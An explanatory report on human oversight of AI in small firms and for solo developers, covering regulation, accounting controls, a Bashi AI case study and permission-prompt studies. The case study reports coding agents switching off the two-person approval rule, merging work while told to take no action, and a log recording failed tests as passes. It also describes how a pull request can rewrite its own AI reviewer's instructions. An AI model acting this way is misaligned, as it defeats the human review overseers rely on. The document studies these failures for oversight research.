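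ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, has a similar effect. An organization that adopts it must carry out internal audits and choose auditors so that the audits are objective and impartial. An auditor can be a colleague or a contractor. Developers probably can't be impartial about their own work, so a one-person firm would in practice have to hire an outside auditor.

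Two US state laws avoid the problem by excluding small developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 does not require even the largest developers to use outside assessors, though they must publish how they use them.

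| Rule | Does it call for a different person? | Position of someone working alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(1)–(4) and 26(2) | Presumed at most | Can oversee a system they built and use |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Required, except in some public uses | Needs an outsider to confirm each match |
| AI Act, Annex VI | No | Can assess their own system |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Required | Must satisfy a notified body |
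| EU code of practice | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Rarely affected |
| NIST, Measure 1.3 | Recommended | Needs an outside assessor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required in effect, for internal audits | Needs an outside auditor |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly below the thresholds |

### Should small actors be exempt?

The usual argument for lighter rules for small firms is that compliance takes up a far larger share of their time. Documenting a hiring tool, for example, takes about as much work for a provider with three employees as for one with three thousand. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the technology trade body ACT, describes the high-risk duties as "disproportionate for small companies" and welcomes the Omnibus for easing them. ACT's members stand to gain from lighter rules, but lawmakers accepted part of the argument. In the Omnibus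 recitals, they note that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and that a strict duty to train staff in AI had been a particular burden on smaller ones.

A firm with one employee has a better argument against a rule that requires two people, because it cannot comply. If the authorities enforce the rule anyway, the firm will probably close, ignore the rule, or invent a reviewer. Inventing a reviewer is the worst outcome for everyone else, because a false record of review is more misleading than no record.

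However, a company's headcount is a poor guide to the harm its AI system can do, which depends on what the system does and to whom. If a three-person company sells a hiring tool to 500 employers, each with 200 applicants a year, the tool scores 100,000 people a year. A large manufacturer's tool for its own recruitment may score only 5,000. An applicant whom either tool wrongly rejects loses the same chance of a job. AI agents make headcount an even poorer guide, because they let a few people run services that once needed a large staff.

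The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, as summarized in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, classify a system as high-risk based on its purpose and area of use, which adding a human reviewer cannot change. Having few employees does not change the system's purpose or area of use either. Small firms also have fewer people who might notice a mistake, so an exemption from outside checks would apply where internal checks are weakest.

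This objection only partly applies to the American thresholds, because the computing power used to train a model is some indication of what it can do. The thresholds would not help with hiring tools, because a model trained with little computing power can reject applicants as unfairly as one trained with a lot.

The EU's compromise on cost, which lightens the paperwork but keeps the underlying requirements, seems about right. But a shorter form doesn't help a firm that has no second person to check it. Helping small firms borrow a reviewer, as the recital on biometric matches already allows, would be more useful. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a new system under a plan agreed with the authorities before releasing it, offer something close to this. Every member state must have one running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, and smaller firms get priority access. But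 the supervision is temporary, so it would be more likely to catch a flaw in Ana's original design than one she introduced a year later.

### Testing whether a reviewer can refuse

Most of these rules accept a single overseer, so it matters a lot whether that person can actually oversee. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which "the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". A person may be formally in charge while lacking the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

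Kasneci and Kasneci want organizations to test a reviewer's power, not just record that a review took place. Their proposals include a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, access to the original evidence, a clear way to override the system or escalate a case, and thresholds at which a release must stop. They suggest measuring the average review time, how often reviewers override or escalate a recommendation, and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

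Simple arithmetic can show whether the time requirement is met. Suppose Ana's tool rejects 340 of 400 applicants, and Chloe has two hours to review the rejections. At three minutes per CV, she can read 40 of them, but reading them all would take 17 hours. If the tool has wrongly rejected five good candidates, a random sample of 40 has about a 47% chance of including at least one of them. So even if Chloe is competent and has full authority to stop the tool, she is more likely than not to find nothing wrong.

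Override rates are harder to interpret. If Chloe approves nearly everything, the tool may be very good or she may not be looking, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. To help tell them apart, Ben could plant some strong CVs in the rejected pile and see whether Chloe catches them. In a small firm, however, the numbers are low. If she catches 12 of 20 planted CVs, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

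A lone developer has the authority and evidence to oversee the work, but tends to lack the time and a reason to reject changes, since each rejected change is their own work and often their own income. They can set themselves a review budget and have a program plant errors at random, but they can drop these self-imposed checks at any time.

Regulators have not settled how to test for any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. Small firms will prefer the checklist. If it only requires the firm to confirm that it has named a competent overseer, Ana can truthfully write down her own name. A more useful checklist would require the firm to record when the overseer last stopped or reversed something, how long the review took,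 and what evidence they looked at. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new data, so it remains to be shown that firms that pass such tests catch more mistakes.

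## Small teams: who decides when agents act through staff accounts

Ana, Ben and Chloe's firm is invented. Most of the evidence on how real small firms divide their duties comes from accounting, where regulators and fraud investigators have long collected figures. A three-person software team at Bashi AI has also published a detailed report of what happened when its coding agents worked through staff accounts.

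### Weak controls in small firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to report whether their internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, are working. They must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in these controls that leaves more than a remote chance of missing a significant error. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) examined 261 companies that disclosed at least one. Their median stock market value was $131 million, compared with $235 million for other listed companies. But size, even combined with complexity, profits, industry and choice of auditor, did little to predict which companies would disclose a weakness.

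*Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) found a similar pattern in 779 companies. Smaller, younger and financially weaker companies tended to have the more serious problems, which affected the whole company rather than a single account. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) links company-wide weaknesses to a higher risk of fraudulent financial reporting.

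Ge and McVay counted 493 weaknesses, and 45 of them were a lack of separation of duties. Those cases were spread almost evenly across company sizes, from the smallest fifth of the sample to the largest. Having too few accountants was only sometimes the cause. A company can have plenty of staff and still let one person approve an invoice and sign the check that pays it.

Staff shortages matter more among the smallest listed companies, mostly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. *SOX 404 Disclosures* (Whalen and Manyak, 2020) reports that about 40% of them declared their controls ineffective for 2019, compared with about 6% among larger companies. Having too few people to separate duties was their second most common reason, after poorly trained accounting staff. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because outside auditors assess the larger companies while managers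 of the smaller ones assess their own controls. But managers have a reason to be lenient with themselves, so the real gap may be even wider.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) still lists separation of duties among the five most common themes in companies' disclosures.

### What fraud figures can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about the largest recent case in which someone defrauded their own employer. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. The median loss was about the same at organizations with fewer than 100 employees ($126,000) as at those with 10,000 or more ($123,000), though the small organizations probably had far less to spare.

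Small organizations also had less oversight. Managers carried out regular reviews at 41% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 79% of larger ones, and surprise audits took place at 16% and 52% respectively. Tampering with checks and other payments, which separation of duties is meant to make difficult, occurred in 18% of cases at small organizations and 8% at larger ones.

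Among firms of all sizes, the median loss was $84,000 where managers carried out reviews and $186,000 where they did not. Size probably does not explain this difference, since losses varied little with size. But a firm that reviews its managers' and employees' work is likely to be careful in other ways, so the reviews may not account for the whole difference.

These figures cannot show how likely a small firm is to suffer fraud, because every organization in the survey was a victim and the survey covers only discovered frauds. The difference in losses between small and large organizations also varies between surveys. The Journal of Accountancy (2018) reported that small businesses lost nearly twice as much as larger ones in ACFE's 2018 survey, but the same amount in the 2016 survey. The category "fewer than 100 employees" includes everything from a sole trader to a firm with several departments.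 Separation of duties is not one of the 18 controls ACFE asks about.

The accounting evidence suggests that smaller organizations tend to have fewer independent checks, often because they lack the staff. It includes little about honest mistakes or AI, and none of it examines three-person firms separately.

### How Bashi AI set up its two-person rule

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit reports for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a common outside review of how a company safeguards customer data. Under SOC 2, companies are expected to authorize, test and approve software changes in a controlled way, but not specifically to involve two people. Bashi AI chose a two-person rule to show that it controlled its changes. A change could enter the main branch,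 the official copy of the code, or be released to customers only after it passed an automated test and was approved from an account other than the author's.

Manji and the two engineers all used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Manji ran many sessions at once, assigning some to write code, one to review the engineers' pull requests and submit approvals, and another to carry out the merges. These agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and used Manji's, which also had permission to change the approval rule.

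Three people can follow a two-person rule even when one is away. The volume of work was a bigger problem than headcount. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji estimates that agents contributed to at least 657 of them. The 263 changes counted earlier all entered the main branch in the last two weeks of that period. The agent-built change that Manji presents as typical altered 922 lines. At half an hour each, reading all 263 changes carefully would take about 130 hours, more than half of three people's working time over two weeks. Nobody recorded how long the reviews took.

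### Matching approvals to agents

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved, and when. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, including the commands the agent issued. Manji searched these transcripts for commands that approved or merged pull requests, then matched each one to the event that followed on GitHub, usually within ten minutes. Of 30 matches checked by hand, 29 were correct. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about a month, so they went back only to 14 September, but they covered the whole period in which the team worked under the rule.

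Manji also checked every merge against GitHub's records instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced the rule. A merge passed if, before it happened, another account had approved the exact version being merged and the required test had succeeded on that version.

| Period | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 |

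All six failures in the enforced period were merges into working branches, which are temporary copies of the code that the rule did not cover. All 263 merges into the main branch passed. The next table groups them by whose account opened the pull request and whose account approved it.

| Opened through | Approved through | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's account, by an agent | An engineer's account | 185 |
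| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, by an agent | 71 |

The bottom row contains the 71 merges whose only approval was one an agent had submitted as Manji. From 28 September onward, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval.

### Why the 71 decisions are unknown

The evidence does not show whether a second person checked the 71 changes, because GitHub stores the same record in two different cases. Manji might read an engineer's change, decide it is sound, and tell an agent to approve it, in which case a second person has made the decision. Or an agent might read the change, find nothing wrong, and approve it while Manji is at lunch, in which case no second person has decided anything.

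Both kinds of approval are among the 71, though the agents that decided alone had instructions to look hard for faults. Manji's transcripts show the agent's review and the command it issued, but not whether Manji read the change, so they are not enough to tell the two kinds apart. Most of the approval commands went through a script that submitted an approval only if every automated check had passed, so those approvals are evidence that the checks passed, but not of anyone's judgment.

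A second person may therefore have judged most of these 71 changes or almost none of them. The other 192 merges are also uncertain, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and so nobody can confirm that the engineers submitted their own approvals. The 71 merges are 27% of the total, but the actual rate of missing human review could be lower or higher.

### When the rule was off

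The approval rule held from 3 October partly because nobody switched it off. Agents had switched it off several times before then. On 25 September, one agent extended the rule to cover administrators, and about an hour later another lifted it. Agents then merged nine changes before restoring the rule that afternoon. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. From 30 September, during an emergency effort to fix security problems, scripts lifted the rule for individual merges.

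Emergency exceptions can be legitimate, and auditors treat a late approval under a recorded procedure differently from no approval. Of the 18 merges that failed Manji's test in the transition period, 14 were approved afterwards and four never were. But the same login worked for both approving changes and suspending the approval rule, and agents made every change to the rule that Manji found in the transcripts.

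One of these suspensions exposed a mistake in the team's own tools. On 1 October, a merge script recorded four changes as having passed the required test. Three had failed it, and the test had not started for the fourth. The script had read a general status for each pull request instead of the result of the required test. With GitHub's enforcement off, nothing else stopped the merges, and the company's change log recorded all four as successes. The original test results were still correct, but someone had to check them to find the error.

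Agents also acted where the rule did not apply. On 14 October, one agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had changed since an engineer approved them, and tests on the new versions began several minutes after the merges. The merges broke no rule, and the combined change got a fresh approval and a passing test before it entered the main branch. But GitHub's history lists the technical lead as the person who made all seven merges, although an agent planned and carried them out.

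Instructions alone were not enough to stop agents from acting without permission. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team accumulated 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only three were fully enforced by a technical barrier, and 35 existed only as text for later agents to read.

### What the reviewers read

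An approval can be hard to interpret even when a person definitely gave it. After the study period, Manji asked the two engineers how far they agreed, on a scale of one to five, that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered three and the other four. The engineer who answered three explained that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post.

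That is a human decision, but a limited one. Someone who checks an agent's findings can reject a false alarm, but may never see a fault that the agent missed, so the engineer's errors are likely to be correlated with the review agent's. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or extreme values, and added little when they only reread the same code or repeated the automated tests.

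The effort behind an approval also varied widely. After 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had since changed the code, and in 29 of those cases the change only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer said re-approving unchanged work took "close to zero effort". GitHub records such an approval the same way as one that took an hour of testing.

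In the two conditional approvals described earlier, it was known who made the decision, but the record left out the condition. The engineer had put the required fix on a separate to-do list and, after the merge, wrote it for one of the two changes. Bashi AI's reviewers used GitHub's formal request for changes instead on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged from 28 September onward.

### How far one case goes

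The study covers one company and one codebase, with only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji, its main subject, directed the agents, controlled the approval settings, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Manji also manages the two engineers who answered the survey, which may have made them less critical.

Manji's GitHub plan gave no access to the full history of the approval settings, so the dates of the suspensions come from transcripts and the company's change log. Agents helped write that log, which also recorded the four false passes. The transcripts would not show any settings changed through GitHub's website.

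The main counts are more reliable because they come from GitHub's own records, and they do not make the company look good. Manji plans to release the scripts used to produce them, but outsiders will not be able to repeat the analysis because the records are confidential. The findings show that approvals can become meaningless in this way, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

No auditor has tested the company's controls yet. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor to look. Manji also expects the auditor to assume the technical lead personally gave the approvals unless the company explains otherwise, which it plans to do.

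### An account is not a decision

Counting the accounts that approved a change used to be a reasonable substitute for checking that a second person had judged it. When staff submitted their own approvals, each one showed that somebody had opened the pull request and chosen to approve it. That person may not have read the change, but they had a chance to object.

Once an agent can use a staff account, an approval shows only that someone or something with the right login sent a command. Manji points out that this weakness is older than agents, since people have always shared passwords and let assistants sign for them. Agents made it routine, however. When an assistant signs for the boss a few times a month, colleagues may remember the exceptions, but at Bashi AI every approval the engineers received from Manji's account in the final weeks came from an agent.

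The same thing could happen in a large company, but small teams are more exposed because one account often carries several roles. Manji's account had permission to write code, approve other people's code, merge it and change the rules, and any agent using the account had the same permissions. Accountants have long worried about this concentration of power in managers. In ACFE's survey, the main weakness behind 19% of the frauds was that someone overrode an existing control. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Nothing suggests fraud at Bashi AI, but a careless or misdirected agent using the technical lead's account would have had the same access as a dishonest technical lead.

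Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals, but three days after the study ended, the agents were still using the lead's account. Separate accounts would show whether a person or an agent had submitted an approval, but not how much of the change that person had read, as the engineers' answers make clear.

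## Solo developers: review rules and permission prompts

The engineers at Bashi AI could at least ask one another to review a change. A developer working alone has only the code-hosting site's review settings and the coding agent's permission prompts.

Suppose Maya runs a booking service for music teachers by herself. She asks GitHub's Copilot agent to write a feature that tidies her database by deleting any account nobody has logged into for two years. She has forgotten that some teachers pay by the year and never log in, because their pupils book through a link. Her request is a mistake, but the agent has no obvious reason to question it.

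### One change on GitHub

Copilot writes the code and some tests, then opens a pull request. By default, GitHub does not run the project's automated jobs, including its tests, on Copilot's code until a person clicks a button, because those jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub advises people to inspect the change before clicking and watch for edits to the files that define the jobs. This check works even in a one-person project because it guards against the agent, and Maya did not write the agent's code.

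The tests pass because Copilot wrote them to match the developer's request, so she has little reason to look further. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the checks fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

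If Maya's project requires an approval, hers does not count under GitHub's rule on Copilot, and the coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. She has to remove the requirement or bypass it as an administrator, either of which takes seconds, or find another reviewer.

GitHub's terms of service still make Maya responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the code before she uses it. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared terms like these with the documentation of four coding tools. They found no record in any of the tools that would show whether a user had checked the code. They also found no duty to check it in three of GitHub's documents for business customers, although other law may impose one. Under these documents, a lone developer therefore has a more explicit duty to check the code than a corporation with hundreds of possible reviewers.

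### Letting Copilot approve

Maya can also let Copilot's automated reviewer supply the missing approval, because she administers her one-person project and controls that setting. She turns it on and requests a review, which GitHub says usually takes less than 30 seconds. AINauten's *Copilot code review* reports that the reviewer can also automatically check pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent. The approval rule stays on and the project's history records each approval, but no second person has seen the changes.

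GitHub puts some limits on these approvals. If anyone adds code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a colleague's would. An administrator can also restrict which files Copilot may approve. Maya could let it approve changes to her help pages but not to the code that handles customer accounts. Since nobody else can approve the account code, she would then have to bypass the rule for the changes that most need a review.

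Developers can also add files to the project that tell Copilot what to look for in a review. Copilot reads the version in the branch under review, not the merged one. GitHub's reason is that people can then test new instructions before merging them, but this also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review. Maya, or an agent working for her, could add a line telling the reviewer to ignore deletions. Here one person writes the pull request, controls the reviewer's instructions and decides whether its approval counts, even if a second AI model can be a fairly independent reader.

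### What standards ask of a single maintainer

Many people may rely on software that one person maintains, so security standards have had to set expectations for such projects. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to its users. It has four levels of requirements for source code.

| Level | Main requirement | Can one person meet it? |
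|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Yes |
| 2 | Preserve its history, with evidence of who changed what and when | Yes |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own technical rules continuously | Yes |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to protected branches | No |

SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an approval from Copilot would not help Maya reach Level 4. Having an agent write the code would not help either. A change written by a trusted person must be reviewed by one other trusted person, and a change written by an agent must be reviewed by two, so Maya is one person short in both cases.

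The standard lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project uses, and bots that move code between projects. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts and have an identity and code that no single person can influence. A general coding agent that follows whatever instructions Maya types seems a poor fit for this exemption.

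SLSA's contributors had earlier put off two-party review because they could not agree on it. SLSA (2025) called it the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code, but acknowledged that small projects can find it very difficult. Requiring it only at the top level allowed single maintainers to reach Level 3 without it. This compromise is sensible because the standard does not treat any substitute as equal to a second person, and users can see which level the software reached.

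Level 3 also puts a little pressure on a lone developer. If Maya claims that every change passes her tests before a merge, then switches that rule off for one change, her claim lapses. She can make it again only starting from a later version.

Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, is harder on small projects. Its Code-Review check looks at whether a project requires a review before each merge. *Code Review*, a copy of the check from the security vendor Xygeni, lists it as high severity. The rationale is that reviewers can spot accidental vulnerabilities and detect or deter an attacker, including one who has taken over a contributor's account.

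A one-person project will probably do badly on this check even if its owner is careful. By Scorecard's own account, no set of checks can satisfy everyone, and a total score does not show which practices a project follows. The bestpractices.dev criteria for a separate security badge accept single-maintainer projects as one of several arrangements that have worked. A company deciding whether to depend on Maya's code would learn more from the individual checks than from the total.

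In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 32.5% of whom said they were freelance or independent. Only 21% of all respondents relied on another developer to review an agent's code, and 12% relied on another AI tool, but half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. These figures suggest that reviewing an agent's work without a colleague is common, but they do not show what share of projects have only one person, because the respondents were volunteers and a freelancer may work in a client's team.

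### Approving actions one at a time

A pull request shows what an agent wrote but not everything it did. While working, the agent may delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code. Many coding agents therefore ask permission as they go. If Maya uses Anthropic's Claude Code in manual mode, it stops before running a command or modifying a file so that she can approve or reject the action. For a lone developer, these prompts may be the most frequent form of oversight.

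Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are more likely to reject its plans for whole tasks, turning down 39% of them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

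Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about the prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster.

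An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless. The lower approval rate for plans does not prove it either. Plans may be worse than commands, or people may reject a plan because they want to adjust it, which takes little effort. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

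### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI system that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to work out the full comparison.

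| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 17 of them, not six. Those commands were apparently harder for people to spot too.

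Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

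### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The sample is large enough that chance is not the main concern, and the testers' true rate is plausibly between about 12% and 16%.

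A bigger doubt is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do on their own projects. They had no customers to lose and no data of their own that a command could delete. Maya has both, so she might more carefully read a command that mentions her live database. But ownership does not always make people more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

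People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day's emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They saw a few prompts in plain language, many of which should have been refused, whereas a developer may see hundreds of terse commands that are nearly all harmless. The conditions in Anthropic's test are closer to everyday programming, though its 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

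Sending a risky action to a person for approval helps only if that person is willing to refuse it. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions and sent only the doubtful ones to a person. It sent all seven cases of overreach, and people approved 46% of them.

The classifier's result also needs qualification because Anthropic tested the classifier on clearly dangerous commands, which are presumably easier to recognize than borderline ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

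Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But Willison notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation. One remaining worry is a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running the tests.

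The evidence is good enough to conclude that a long series of prompts is weak protection for a typical user. It does not show how much a careful developer would catch on a project they own. Fewer people will now see the prompts. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If Maya has never changed her settings, a classifier from the company that made her agent now handles most of the permission prompts she used to answer.

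### What experienced users do instead

Experienced users had begun to give up permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one message from the user and the work the agent does in response.

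Anthropic interprets the growing use of automatic approval as trust building up gradually. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was then the default and some users may just have taken time to change it. The rise in interruptions could also be partly a side effect of automatic approval, since someone who approves every step can correct the agent at the next prompt, while someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt.

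Watching an agent and interrupting it can still be a reasonable way to oversee it, because the developer can save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. But this works only while they are watching, and a lone developer who leaves an agent running overnight has nobody to take over. The figures also do not separate interruptions that prevented harm from those that only changed minor details.

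### Where to put the human decision

The most common permission prompts give users the least information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval. Plans and side-by-side views of edited files give the user the most information, but most prompts show a single line of raw command. If Maya's agent asks to run "python3 cleanup.py", the prompt does not show what the script deletes, or whether it will run on a test copy or on her live database.

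*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Plans suit human judgment better than permission prompts do, partly because there are fewer of them. If Maya answers 100 prompts in an afternoon at 10 seconds each, she spends about 17 minutes on them and learns little from any one. In the same time she could read two or three plans properly. Plans also concern things she knows better than any classifier, such as what she wanted and which customers matter. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they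 asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Classifiers, by contrast, are good at recognizing danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the pull request's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A developer who states clearly what the agent may and may not touch therefore gives the classifier better evidence of what they have agreed to.

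Rejecting a plan is also clearer than rejecting a command. If Maya refuses one deletion, the agent may look for another way to delete the same accounts, because it cannot tell whether she objected to that command or to the whole idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean. Rejecting a plan comes closer to this, since it stops the approach before the agent starts.

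A person should still make some decisions after the planning stage, because an agent can depart from an approved plan and some actions are too risky to leave to a classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine. A lone developer could personally carry out a handful of these actions, such as deleting live data or releasing to customers. It helps to choose them in advance. One group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for their assistant, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. A rule of "never" does not depend on how tired the developer is, although a developer working alone can always change the rule.

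Reading the plan carefully might even save the teachers' accounts, though Maya wrote the faulty request herself. A plan that only repeats her instruction to delete inactive accounts will look right to her, but she could ask the agent to count the affected accounts first and list what they have in common. If the plan shows that 60 of the 400 accounts have a paid subscription, she will probably see her mistake. If neither she nor the agent thinks to check for subscriptions, she will approve the plan, the tests will pass, and the paying customers will lose their accounts.

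## Self-hosted open models: oversight without a provider

Maya has no colleague, but the company that runs the AI model behind her coding agent can set rules for her, watch for abuse and close her account. She could do without that company by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) are available to anyone, and running it on hardware she controls. This is called self-hosting. She might well want to self-host because her database holds children's names and their parents' phone numbers.

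### What a hosted service adds

A company that hosts a model sets usage rules and can automatically monitor requests and answers for abuse. It can also keep logs that customers cannot edit and suspend customers' accounts. If the model is faulty, the company can withdraw or repair it for everyone at once. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, points out that these mechanisms largely disappear once a developer publishes the model's weights.

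How many of them a user keeps depends on where the model and the agent run. Many people use an arrangement in between, such as Claude Code, in which the agent software runs on their own computer but sends each step to a hosted model.

| Check | Hosted agent and model | Local agent, hosted model | Downloaded weights, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Provider can enforce them | Provider can enforce them | A license at most, and nobody sees a breach |
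| Automated monitoring | Can cover everything the agent does | Covers what passes between agent and model | None, unless the operator installs it |
| Logs held by another party | Whole session | Exchange with the model | None |
| Account suspension | Stops the agent | Stops the agent until the operator connects another model | Impossible |
| Withdrawal or repair | Provider does it for everyone | Provider repairs the model; operator updates the agent | Operator must hear of the fault and install a new version |

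The table shows what a provider can do, though providers vary in how much of it they do. None would have saved the music teachers' accounts, because providers look for fraud and hacking and don't know which customers pay by the year. But a provider can refuse, deter and testify, which a developer cannot do alone.

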